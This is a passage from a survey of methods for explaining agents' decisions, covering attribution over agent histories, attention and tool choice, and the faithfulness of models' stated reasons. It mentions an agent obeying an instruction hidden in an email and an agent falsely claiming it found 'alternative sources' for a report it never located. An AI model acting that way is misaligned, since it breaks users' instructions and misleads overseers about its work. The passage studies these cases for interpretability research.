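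The test case is a controller for four connected water tanks. It sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the lower tanks, 1 and 2, at their target levels. To answer questions about which inputs matter, the coordinator runs DeepSHAP, which divides the difference between the network's current output and a baseline output among the network's inputs. For example, if a controller set the voltage to 5 plus 10 times the error in a tank's level, and that error was 0.3 instead of its average of 0.1, the error would contribute 10 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 2 volts.

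In the published example, DeepSHAP found that the voltage of pump 1 depended most on the error in tank 2, and the voltage of pump 2 most on the error in tank 1. The explainer turned the chart into text. It is also prompted to relate the result to how the tanks work, so it may add that water from one pump affects several tanks. That could be true of the tanks without being part of what the network computed. Readers would find it hard to tell which parts of such an explanation come from DeepSHAP and which from the language model's knowledge of water tanks.

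The system can also answer questions about different behaviour. If a user asks for a more cautious controller, it makes each voltage move only part of the way towards the agent's choice:

new voltage = previous voltage + α × (agent's voltage − previous voltage).

With α = 0.3, a previous voltage of 2 and an agent's choice of 4, the new voltage is 2.6. The system then simulates the result. In one run, tank 1 had briefly moved away from its target before approaching it, and the user asked about the opposite behaviour. In the simulation, this effect disappeared from tank 1 but got worse in tank 2, so overall control suffered. Because the system changed the action and measured the consequences, the result is evidence of how the agent's action helped.

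The coordinator chose the right kind of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions when it used GPT-4.1 and had a few examples, and for 85.0% when it used the smallest model and had none. These scores measure whether the system understood the question. The researchers judged the final explanations only by reading them, so nobody knows how often the explainer misreads a chart, as GPT-4o did with Towers's predictions.

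### Turning explanations back into rules

One way to check a description of a policy is to follow it and see whether it leads to the same actions. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built around this idea. A language model turns the user's question into a database search. Ordinary code converts measurements into levels such as "low" and "high", groups similar states, lists the conditions in which the agent takes an action, and uses a template to put those conditions into words. The researchers also tried three language models in place of the template, but the models left out some of the information.

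In one example, an agent tilts mobile-phone antennas. When asked "When will you uptilt?", the system lists conditions such as low throughput and low signal strength, joined by "and" and "or". To test such a list, the system treats each condition as a rule. If the agent tilted the antenna up in 80 of the 100 recorded states that met a condition, the rule for tilting up gets a weight of 0.8. In a new state, the system picks the action with the highest total weight.

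Terra and colleagues then measured how often the rules matched the agent's recorded actions and how much reward they earned when they controlled the environment themselves. The two measures can disagree:

| Antenna controller | Agent's actions matched | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 11.08 |
| Rules with two levels per measurement | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Rules with six levels per measurement | 80.2% | 10.10 |

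The rules that matched fewer of the agent's actions earned slightly more reward, so reward is a poor test of whether a description fits a particular agent. Rules can also match most of an agent's actions and still make serious mistakes. In CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, a few wrong moves in critical states are enough to drop the pole. Two-level rules matched 73.2% of the agent's actions in this game on average but earned only 17.4% of the highest reward in the comparison.

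More accurate rules also tend to be longer. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the best-matching rules agreed with 93.7% of the agent's actions but needed an average of 18.7 conditions. A language model could shorten these to a readable paragraph, but the 93.7% score would apply only to the full list. To score the paragraph, the researchers would need to convert it back into rules and test those.

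Templates also make it possible to prove properties of a description. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarise the behaviour of teams whose agents act separately, using a diagram that shows which tasks came before others. They prove that the diagram includes every task completed in the episode and preserves the order of each agent's tasks. Suppose agent 2 completes task A and then joins agent 4 for task C, while agent 1 completes task B elsewhere. The agents' individual records don't establish whether B came before C. In the resulting text, A must therefore be complete before C, but B *may* need to be.

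In two user studies, the diagrams and explanations significantly improved people's answers to questions about the agents. A language model could easily drop the cautious "may". But "must" is still too strong if the team does A first only out of habit. HEX-RL's counts have the same problem with the mailbox.

### Training an explainer on a reader's guesses

*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses readers' predictions to train an explainer, a language model that explains an agent's actions. The explainer sees the previous states, actions and rewards, but not the action it has to explain, so it can't simply restate that action. Other language models read its reasoning and estimate how likely each possible action is. The method rewards the explainer when these readers can infer the agent's action from its text.

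Suppose a unit in StarCraft II attacks enemy 3. Before seeing any explanation, a reader gives this action a probability of 0.25. The probability rises to 0.40 after the explanation's first sentence, falls to 0.35 after the second, and rises to 0.80 after the third. Each sentence's reward is the change in probability, so the rewards are about 0.15, −0.05 and 0.45. Training makes sentences like the first and third more common. The actual system uses related scores instead of plain probabilities, and adds a reward at the end if the reader's best guess is correct.

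The readers are stand-ins for people and can be wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore train a further model, a *rectified flow*, to turn random noise into the scores that readers give when they infer the right action. The explainer learns from this model's scores. If the readers' errors are random noise with spread σᵣ, and the flow starts from noise with spread σ, the error in the reward scores has the bound

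ε + L√n |σ − σᵣ|,

where n is the number of possible actions, ε is how imperfectly the flow fits the readers' scores, and L is a factor that is often close to 1. Without the flow, the second term is √n σᵣ. With four actions, σᵣ = 1.2, σ = 1 and L = 1, that term falls from 2.4 to 0.4. The result depends on the errors being random. If all the readers share a preference for sensible-sounding reasons, the flow may well learn that preference too.

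On StarCraft II, GPT-4o inferred the agent's action from 76.4% of the explanations. The figure was 64.0% when the explainer learned directly from the readers' scores, and about 72% for each of the two best competing training methods. Some explanations named the action outright, but hiding those words lowered the figure only to 74.3%. In a user study, 45 participants predicted the right answer 89.2% of the time, against 63.5% for the better of two alternatives. That study used multiple-choice maths problems, so it doesn't show that people can predict a game-playing agent from these explanations.

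Prediction is a sensible measure of an explanation's usefulness, because someone who works beside a robot or rides in a self-driving car often needs to know what it will do next. But a false reason can predict just as well as a true one. Suppose the StarCraft unit always attacks the nearest enemy, and in 90 of 100 recorded states the nearest enemy is also the weakest. A reader who believes the false explanation "it attacks the weakest enemy" will predict correctly in those 90 states and wrongly in the other ten. Testing only on states where the nearest and weakest enemies differ would expose the error, but the false explanation would usually score well on a random sample.

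Explaining each action separately makes the error harder to catch. An explainer that has learned to predict the unit's targets could cite weakness in the 90 states where it fits and some other reason in the remaining ten. Each explanation would help the reader predict the right action, but together they would misdescribe the policy. Rules such as Terra and colleagues' are easier to refute because the same account has to hold across all states.

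The same training also works when there is no network to inspect. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model for reasoning that led to accurate predictions of people's risky choices. The model predicted the choices well and wrote detailed explanations, which are useful for generating theories about how people decide. But accurate predictions can't confirm that anyone reasoned the way the model described.

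### What the writer loses without attention

These methods cover much more than explanations from attention weights, which concern only one step. SySLLM can find a pattern across 50 episodes, and TalkToAgent can answer questions about things the agent never did. Most of these methods also work with any agent whose behaviour can be recorded. The text they produce is easier to read than a highlighted image or a list of facts such as "egg is interactable".

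However, a writer who sees only behaviour can't distinguish agents that behave alike for different reasons. One of the two Zork agents described earlier responds to the darkness and the other to the score, but a language model would probably cite the darkness for both, since that is the reason a person would have. Like the Frogger explainer's output, its explanation is a rationalisation, although a much better informed one. More recent language models will probably misread fewer numbers than GPT-4o did, but they can't recover a difference that isn't in the log.

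Attention might reveal the difference if the two networks weighted the score and the room description differently. But the earlier experiments showed that attention weights can also mislead, so a language model given those weights could repeat the same mistake in more fluent prose.

It is better to check the language model's sentence with a perturbation test. If GPT-4 writes that the medic healed someone because there was no rubble in the way, a researcher can add rubble to the recorded state and run the policy again to see whether the medic still heals someone. The researcher needs to be able to run the agent as well as read its logs, but doesn't need access to its weights.

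## Explaining the actions of language-model agents from their history (2025–2026)

Before each action, a language-model agent receives a record of the run so far, which can include the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the results of tool calls, notes from earlier sessions (the agent's memory) and the model's earlier reasoning. This record is the agent's state. It is already in words, so it needs no captions, unlike the grid worlds that SySLLM summarises. In a long run it can fill many pages, and the hard part is finding the passage that led to a particular action.

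Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *The Why Behind the Action* with a customer-service agent. A user asks for an update on a late parcel, and the agent immediately issues a refund. Nothing in the run has failed, and the customer may well be pleased, so a search for errors would find nothing. The agent issues the refund because its memory contains a note that earlier refunds earned high ratings.

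### Scoring the history piece by piece

Qian and colleagues first cut the history into pieces. Each piece is one message, thought, tool call, tool result or memory lookup. They then give the model the first piece, the first two pieces, the first three, and so on. Each time, they measure how likely the model is to produce the action a that it took in the real run:

ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

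Here C₁ to Cᵢ are the first i pieces, and gᵢ is the *temporal gain* of piece i. During this procedure, the model only assigns a probability to each part of an action whose wording the researchers already know, without writing anything new.

Suppose the natural-log probability of the refund is −12 after the developer's instructions, −11.5 after the user's question, −4 after the memory about ratings and −3.8 after the parcel's tracking result. The gains are 0.5 for the question, 7.5 for the memory and 0.2 for the tracking result. The memory therefore makes the refund about 1,800 times as likely (e^7.5), compared with about 1.6 times for the question (e^0.5).

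The second stage looks inside the pieces with high gains and scores each sentence s. If c is the history up to and including the piece, the two parts of the score are

Drop(s) = log p(a | c) − log p(a | c without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | c).

The *drop* measures whether the action needs the sentence, and the *hold* measures whether the sentence is enough by itself. Qian and colleagues add the two together. In the refund example, log p(a | c) is −4. Suppose the memory contains two sentences:

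| Sentence | Log-probability without it | Log-probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Past refunds earned top ratings." | −9 | −6 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| "The customer prefers email." | −4.2 | −11 | 0.2 | −7 | −6.8 |

Adding the drop and the hold cancels log p(a | c) and leaves log p(a | s) − log p(a | c without s). The score therefore compares how likely the action is given only the sentence with how likely it is given the rest of the context. The first term is a little strange, because it gives the model one sentence without instructions, a user or a task.

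The result is a quotation from the history, which a program can easily turn into an explanation such as "The agent issued a refund because its memory records that past refunds earned top ratings." Unlike HEX-RL's templates, this explanation can cite something that happened many steps earlier. It is also based on a measurement of the model that acted, which GPT-4's descriptions of an agent are not. Qian and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both to produce the runs and to compute the scores.

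But the method scores the exact text of the action, which can favour the piece that supplied the wording over the one that supplied the reason. A refund command, for example, might contain a five-digit order number. Before the number appears, the model has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, so the first piece to contain it could gain up to 11.5 for that alone, more than the 7.5 for the memory about ratings. Scoring only the name of the tool would avoid the problem for this command. Qian and colleagues mention other possible measures, such as similarity of meaning, but leave them to future work.

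### Eight test runs

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs. They designed seven and took the eighth, a research question, from GAIA, a public set of tasks for AI assistants.

| What the agent did | Piece with the highest gain |
|---|---|
| Recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be frugal | The user's report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800 |
| Moved a delivery from the front door to the garage | A memory lookup that listed heavy rain and high risk |
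| Suggested gentle exercise | The agent's own earlier reply about the user's knee injury |
| Obeyed an instruction hidden in an email | The text of the email |
| Answered two questions about a document | The user's request (the document also scored highly) |
| Gave the wrong country in answer to a research question | The first search results, which included the word "Belarusian" |
| Wrote a manual based on a report it had failed to find | The user's request, which described the report |
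| Added up the cost of a list of purchases | The file that contained the prices |

The manual is the most interesting case because the attribution scores contradict the agent's account of what it did. The agent claimed to have found "alternative sources", but the scores point to the user's description of the report. The attribution seems to be right, since the log shows that the searches had found nothing relevant.

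The exercise case shows a limitation. The agent's earlier reply had the highest gain, so the explanation would be that the agent suggested gentle exercise because it had already planned to. This is probably true, but most people would want to hear about the user's report of the injury, one piece earlier. A history contains many of the agent's own conclusions, and a conclusion can raise the probability of the next action more than the fact behind it does.

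In some of the other cases, a reader could have found the passage by searching for words that the action repeats. In one case, the agent wrongly answered "Belarus", and the top-scoring sentences contained "Belarusian". Including a simple word search would have made the comparison of methods more informative.

For that comparison, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action. Qian and colleagues kept only the sentences all five had marked, then checked how often each method ranked one of them first. Drop and hold together succeeded 93.75% of the time. The drop alone, known as *leave-one-out*, and ContextCite each succeeded 81.25% of the time. ContextCite removes many random combinations of sentences and fits a simple model to the results. The two percentages equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference may amount to only two pieces of text.

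They also tried a gradient-based method, but it ran out of memory on the longer runs. They name attention as another possible source of sentence scores but do not test it. Like the BDD-X scores, all the comparisons measure agreement with people's guesses, so they are closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

### When two pieces carry the same information

Both scoring methods can mislead when pieces of the history overlap, as causal filtering can when lane markings match. Suppose an agent books room 5 for a meeting, and both an email and a calendar entry give that room. The log-probability of the booking is −10 with neither piece and −2 with either or both. The email comes first, so it has a gain of 8 and the calendar entry has a gain of 0. Leave-one-out scores both at 0, because when either is removed from the full history, the other still gives the room.

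Now suppose the agent needs both pieces, because the email refers to "the usual room" and the calendar entry shows which room that is. The log-probability stays at −10 until both are present.

| How the pieces relate | Gain, email | Gain, calendar | Leave-one-out, email | Leave-one-out, calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent needs both | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

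Temporal gain depends on the order in which the pieces arrive. Leave-one-out handles the second case well, but in the first case it would score both pieces as unimportant. The first case is common for agents, which often quote a tool result in their reasoning and then copy it into memory.

The hold score helps when a piece repeats information. If two sentences in an email both give the room, each has a combined score of −2 − (−2) = 0. An irrelevant sentence would have −10 − (−2) = −8, so both useful sentences rank above it. Qian and colleagues use the hold score only for sentences, not to choose the pieces.

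One alternative is the Shapley value, which averages a piece's gain over every possible order and would give the email and the calendar entry 4 each in both cases. But seven pieces have 5,040 orders, and many of them make no sense, such as those that put a tool result before its tool call. Another option is to remove a piece and let the agent redo everything after it. Later copies of the information would also disappear, unless the agent found it somewhere else. Rerunning the agent takes a lot of computation, and the new run could also differ by chance, so the researcher would need several runs with and without the piece.

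### A benchmark of 1,351 runs

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared temporal gain with leave-one-out on a much larger scale. They collected 1,351 runs from three existing sets of agent tests. The agent carries out the user's task in 409 runs, does something unsafe in 532, and refuses a request in 410. Counting a tool call and its result as one piece, the average length ranges from about 7 to 22 pieces across the groups of runs, and the longest run has 97.

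Each run has one piece labelled as the root cause of the behaviour. Language models did most of the labelling:

1. A language model identifies the behaviour to explain and names its root cause.
2. A program checks the format, for example that the cause comes before the behaviour.
3. A second step uses a language model to judge whether the label fits the definitions.
4. If a label fails either check, a language model repairs it, and the checks run again.

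The paper's list of contributions mentions human review, but its description of the checks includes only these automatic steps. Nobody removed the supposed cause to see whether the agent would have behaved differently. The labels therefore record which piece a language model identified as the cause after reading the log. They are a reasonable guide when the agent does what the user asked, but a weaker one when several pieces could have prompted the same action. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs may have other plausible explanations.

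The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that always names the piece directly before the behaviour. It is calculated from the paper's counts of how often the labelled cause is in that position.

| Behaviour | Runs scored | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out | Preceding piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% | 28.6% |
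| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% | 35.6% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% | 50.1% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% | 37.9% |

Overall, temporal gain does slightly worse than always naming the last thing that happened, and leave-one-out does clearly better. But leave-one-out's advantage over temporal gain disappears when the cause is further back. In the 511 runs where the cause came immediately before the behaviour, leave-one-out found it in about 92% and temporal gain in about 45%. In the 838 runs with at least one piece between the cause and the behaviour, the figures were about 30% and 32%. People most need help finding these distant causes, since they can easily read the last message themselves.

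Repetition may explain much of the difference on users' tasks. The request comes early, and later steps reveal what the user wanted. If a researcher removes the request, the model can still infer it from those steps, so leave-one-out gives it a low score. When other pieces separated the request from the action, leave-one-out ranked it first in only 12% of runs, compared with 47% for temporal gain.

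The poor result for refusals is harder to explain. The labelled cause was often near the top of the ranking by temporal gain, but rarely first. Perhaps the first message in a conversation has a large gain whatever it contains, because it makes any sensible reply, including a refusal, more likely.

Chen and colleagues also labelled intermediate steps in some of the unsafe runs. Leave-one-out ranked 64% to 90% of the steps that helped carry out the action among its top three pieces, depending on the set of tests, but only 21% to 29% of the steps that spread the harmful influence. So the method seems better at finding how an agent carried out an action than what triggered it.

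### Attention and the choice of tool

Researchers can also measure which parts of the history the model attends to. The earlier dispute over classifiers gives reason to doubt that attention identifies the cause of an output. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, tested the question for an agent's choice of tool. (This is a different Chen from the lead author of the benchmark.)

A language-model agent usually receives a list of tools with a description of each. Chen gave three small open models 300 tasks each from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, and had them choose between the tools' names. The models chose the wrong tool in 198 of 900 attempts. In 80% of these failures, the correct tool's description received more attention than any other tool's, compared with 21% expected by chance.

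When the agent chose the wrong tool, it had usually attended most to the description of a different tool. The explanation "the agent chose this tool because it attended to it most" would therefore be false for most of the wrong choices. This failure matters much more in practice than those Jain and Wallace produced by altering attention weights, because here the weights were unaltered.

Chen then changed the attention directly by adding a number δ to the attention scores for one tool's description, which increases the description's share of attention after the softmax. When δ was 8 for the correct tool, the models corrected 90.9% of their failures and got 2.7% of their previous successes wrong. In a separate experiment with four models, boosting a wrong tool's description made the correct choice very unlikely. Attention to a description can therefore affect the choice, even though the model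 often doesn't choose the tool it attends to most.

Chen argues that the usual objection to attention as explanation doesn't apply, because the experiments manipulate attention instead of only observing it. This fairly defends the claim that attention has an effect. But adding 8 to a score multiplies the description's weight by about 3,000 relative to the others, in every layer and every attention mechanism. The effect of such a large change doesn't show that the much smaller natural differences decided a particular choice. When the models could write freely instead of choosing from a list, the same boost reduced the share of correct tool names from 92.9% to 20%. Adding 2 instead of 8 worked much better.

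Moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed only 18.2% of failures, and listing it twice fixed 16.7%. Chen concludes that the models had usually registered the right tool but made the mistake later, when turning this information into a choice. This could save developers time they might otherwise spend rewriting the tool's description.

Attention also improved the choice of tool in a more modest way. When a model was unsure, Chen replaced its first choice with whichever of its top three tools had the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9%. But in a multi-step test based on airline customer service, a similar rule lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. The signal just before the decision was too weak to rely on when the history was long, which is when people would want to use attention to explain an agent.

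### Finding the step where a run failed

Developers often want to know only where a failed run went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues compared two ways of finding this out. In the first, GPT-5 read the logs of an airline customer-service agent and marked whether each run contained any of six kinds of mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the situation. GPT-5 was not told which runs had succeeded.

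The agent lost track of the situation in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but another table in the paper counts 22 and 28. The association is plausible, but losing track may not have caused the failures, since a difficult task could lead to both. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs than in failed ones (45% against 32%), perhaps because agents that attempt more also make more small mistakes.

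For the second approach, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks. They then ranked the kinds of mistake by importance using SHAP, the family of methods that includes TalkToAgent's DeepSHAP. The ranking was sensible but couldn't show which step failed in any particular run, and they conclude that such attribution methods are unreliable for diagnosing agents' failures.

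The experiment doesn't really support such a broad conclusion. SHAP received only six yes-or-no marks for each run, with no record of when the mistakes happened, so no method could have found the step where a run went wrong from those inputs. Temporal gain and leave-one-out are also attribution methods, but they score the history itself and can point to a particular piece of it.

Reading the log doesn't make the step easy to find either. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, used Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, in which people have marked the decisive mistake. Their system works in four stages:

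1. A language model sees the task and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between. It writes down how a correct run should proceed and what could go wrong.
2. The system compares the run with this expectation, picks out suspicious steps, and labels how each one relates to the others. For example, a step may introduce a new error, build on an earlier one, or correct it.
3. For up to three remaining candidates, a language model judges whether correcting that step would have led to the right answer.
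4. It compares the chosen step with its neighbours, in case one of them is a better candidate.

The first stage is a sensible precaution. After an agent makes a mistake, its later steps can be reasonable responses to a false belief, and someone who reads the log from the beginning may come to share that belief.

The best version found the exact step of the marked mistake in 46.0% of runs by automatically assembled teams, which have at most ten steps, and in 29.1% of runs by teams that people had designed. A language model that was simply given the whole log found it in at most 38.8% and 18.9% of runs, respectively. For the teams designed by people, the best version came within five steps of the mistake 53.4% of the time. This would save a developer some reading, but a sentence such as "the run failed because of step 14" would still usually be wrong. Newer language models may do better with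 the same procedure.

Like the benchmark's labels, the third stage relies on a language model's judgement of what would have happened. Rafi and colleagues did not correct the step and rerun the agents. They also assume that a few steps decided the outcome, which may not hold when several minor errors add up. Even a correct answer explains the failure rather than the action. If step 14 was a search for the wrong person, a developer would still want to know what in the history led the agent to search for that person.

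### Asking the agent for its own reason

An agent's written reasoning, or its answer when a user asks why it acted, would be a convenient explanation because neither requires access to probabilities or attention weights.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) measured how faithful models are when they give reasons for their answers to questions. In one question, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model must choose whether the reason was to be helpful or to take credit. Adding the word "secretly" might change the model's answer from the first to the second. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" if the answer changes and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

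Cheah and colleagues computed the correlation between whether an addition changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A correlation of 1 means the two always match. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on sets of questions in which the addition changed the answer half the time. Before training, the correlations were near zero, so the explanations contained almost no information about whether the addition had changed the answer.

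They then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations for mentioning the addition if it had changed the answer and leaving it out if it had not. The correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.40 for random words such as "secretly", and to 0.66 and 0.61 for hints about what a user believed. If the two kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.66 means the explanation is right about the addition 83% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

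This is encouraging, but the figures should be read with some caution. The paper reports the same two results for hints in a different experiment, where the models only had to predict whether the addition had changed their answer, so one pair may be a copying error. The rewards also depended on how the original models had answered. Training could have changed the answers, and Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement.

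The skill also transferred poorly from one kind of influence to another. After training on random words, one model had a correlation of 0.18 on users' hints, and the other showed no transfer. An agent's history can contain many kinds of influence, including memories, tool results and its own earlier plans, so a model that has learned to disclose one kind may not disclose the others.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a task closer to an agent's decision, in which a model follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, which can either reason in words first or decide immediately.

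They used *probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict the model's decision from its internal numbers. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "speak" case above a random "silent" one, so guessing gives 0.5. Before the model began to reason, a probe scored 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 of a classifier that saw only the conversation. After the reasoning, it scored 0.98. This suggests that the model doesn't decide first and invent a justification afterwards. By contrast, when a version of the model was trained to decide without reasoning, a probe could predict its decision almost perfectly at the start (0.997).

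A probe shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Mendi and Bent therefore also cut the reasoning short, which often changed the decision. Even more decisions changed when they replaced the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the usual format rather than from losing the reasons, just as a black patch on an image can affect a driving controller. The first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, so its content had a modest effect.

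Even if the reasoning affects the decision, the stated reason may not be the real one. The conversations had five possible reasons to speak, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. Before further training, the model stated the correct reason 37.8% of the time. Two forms of reinforcement learning raised this to 42.5% and 47.4%. Mendi and Bent point out that the improvement is in how well the stated reason fits the conversation, and that a model can name the right reason for speaking without having acted on it. Probes couldn't settle whether the model had acted on its stated reason. They agreed well with that reason when applied after the reasoning, but the model had already written it down by then, and the probes may have only detected what it wrote. Most of the agreement disappeared when the probes were applied before the reasoning.

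Asking an agent for reasons can also change the behaviour being explained. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, this fell to 23.2%, but the share of moments when it should have spoken and didn't rose from 2.6% to 57.9%. If a developer runs an agent without reasoning to save time, and turns reasoning on only to investigate a strange decision, the agent may give a plausible explanation for a choice it would not have made without reasoning.
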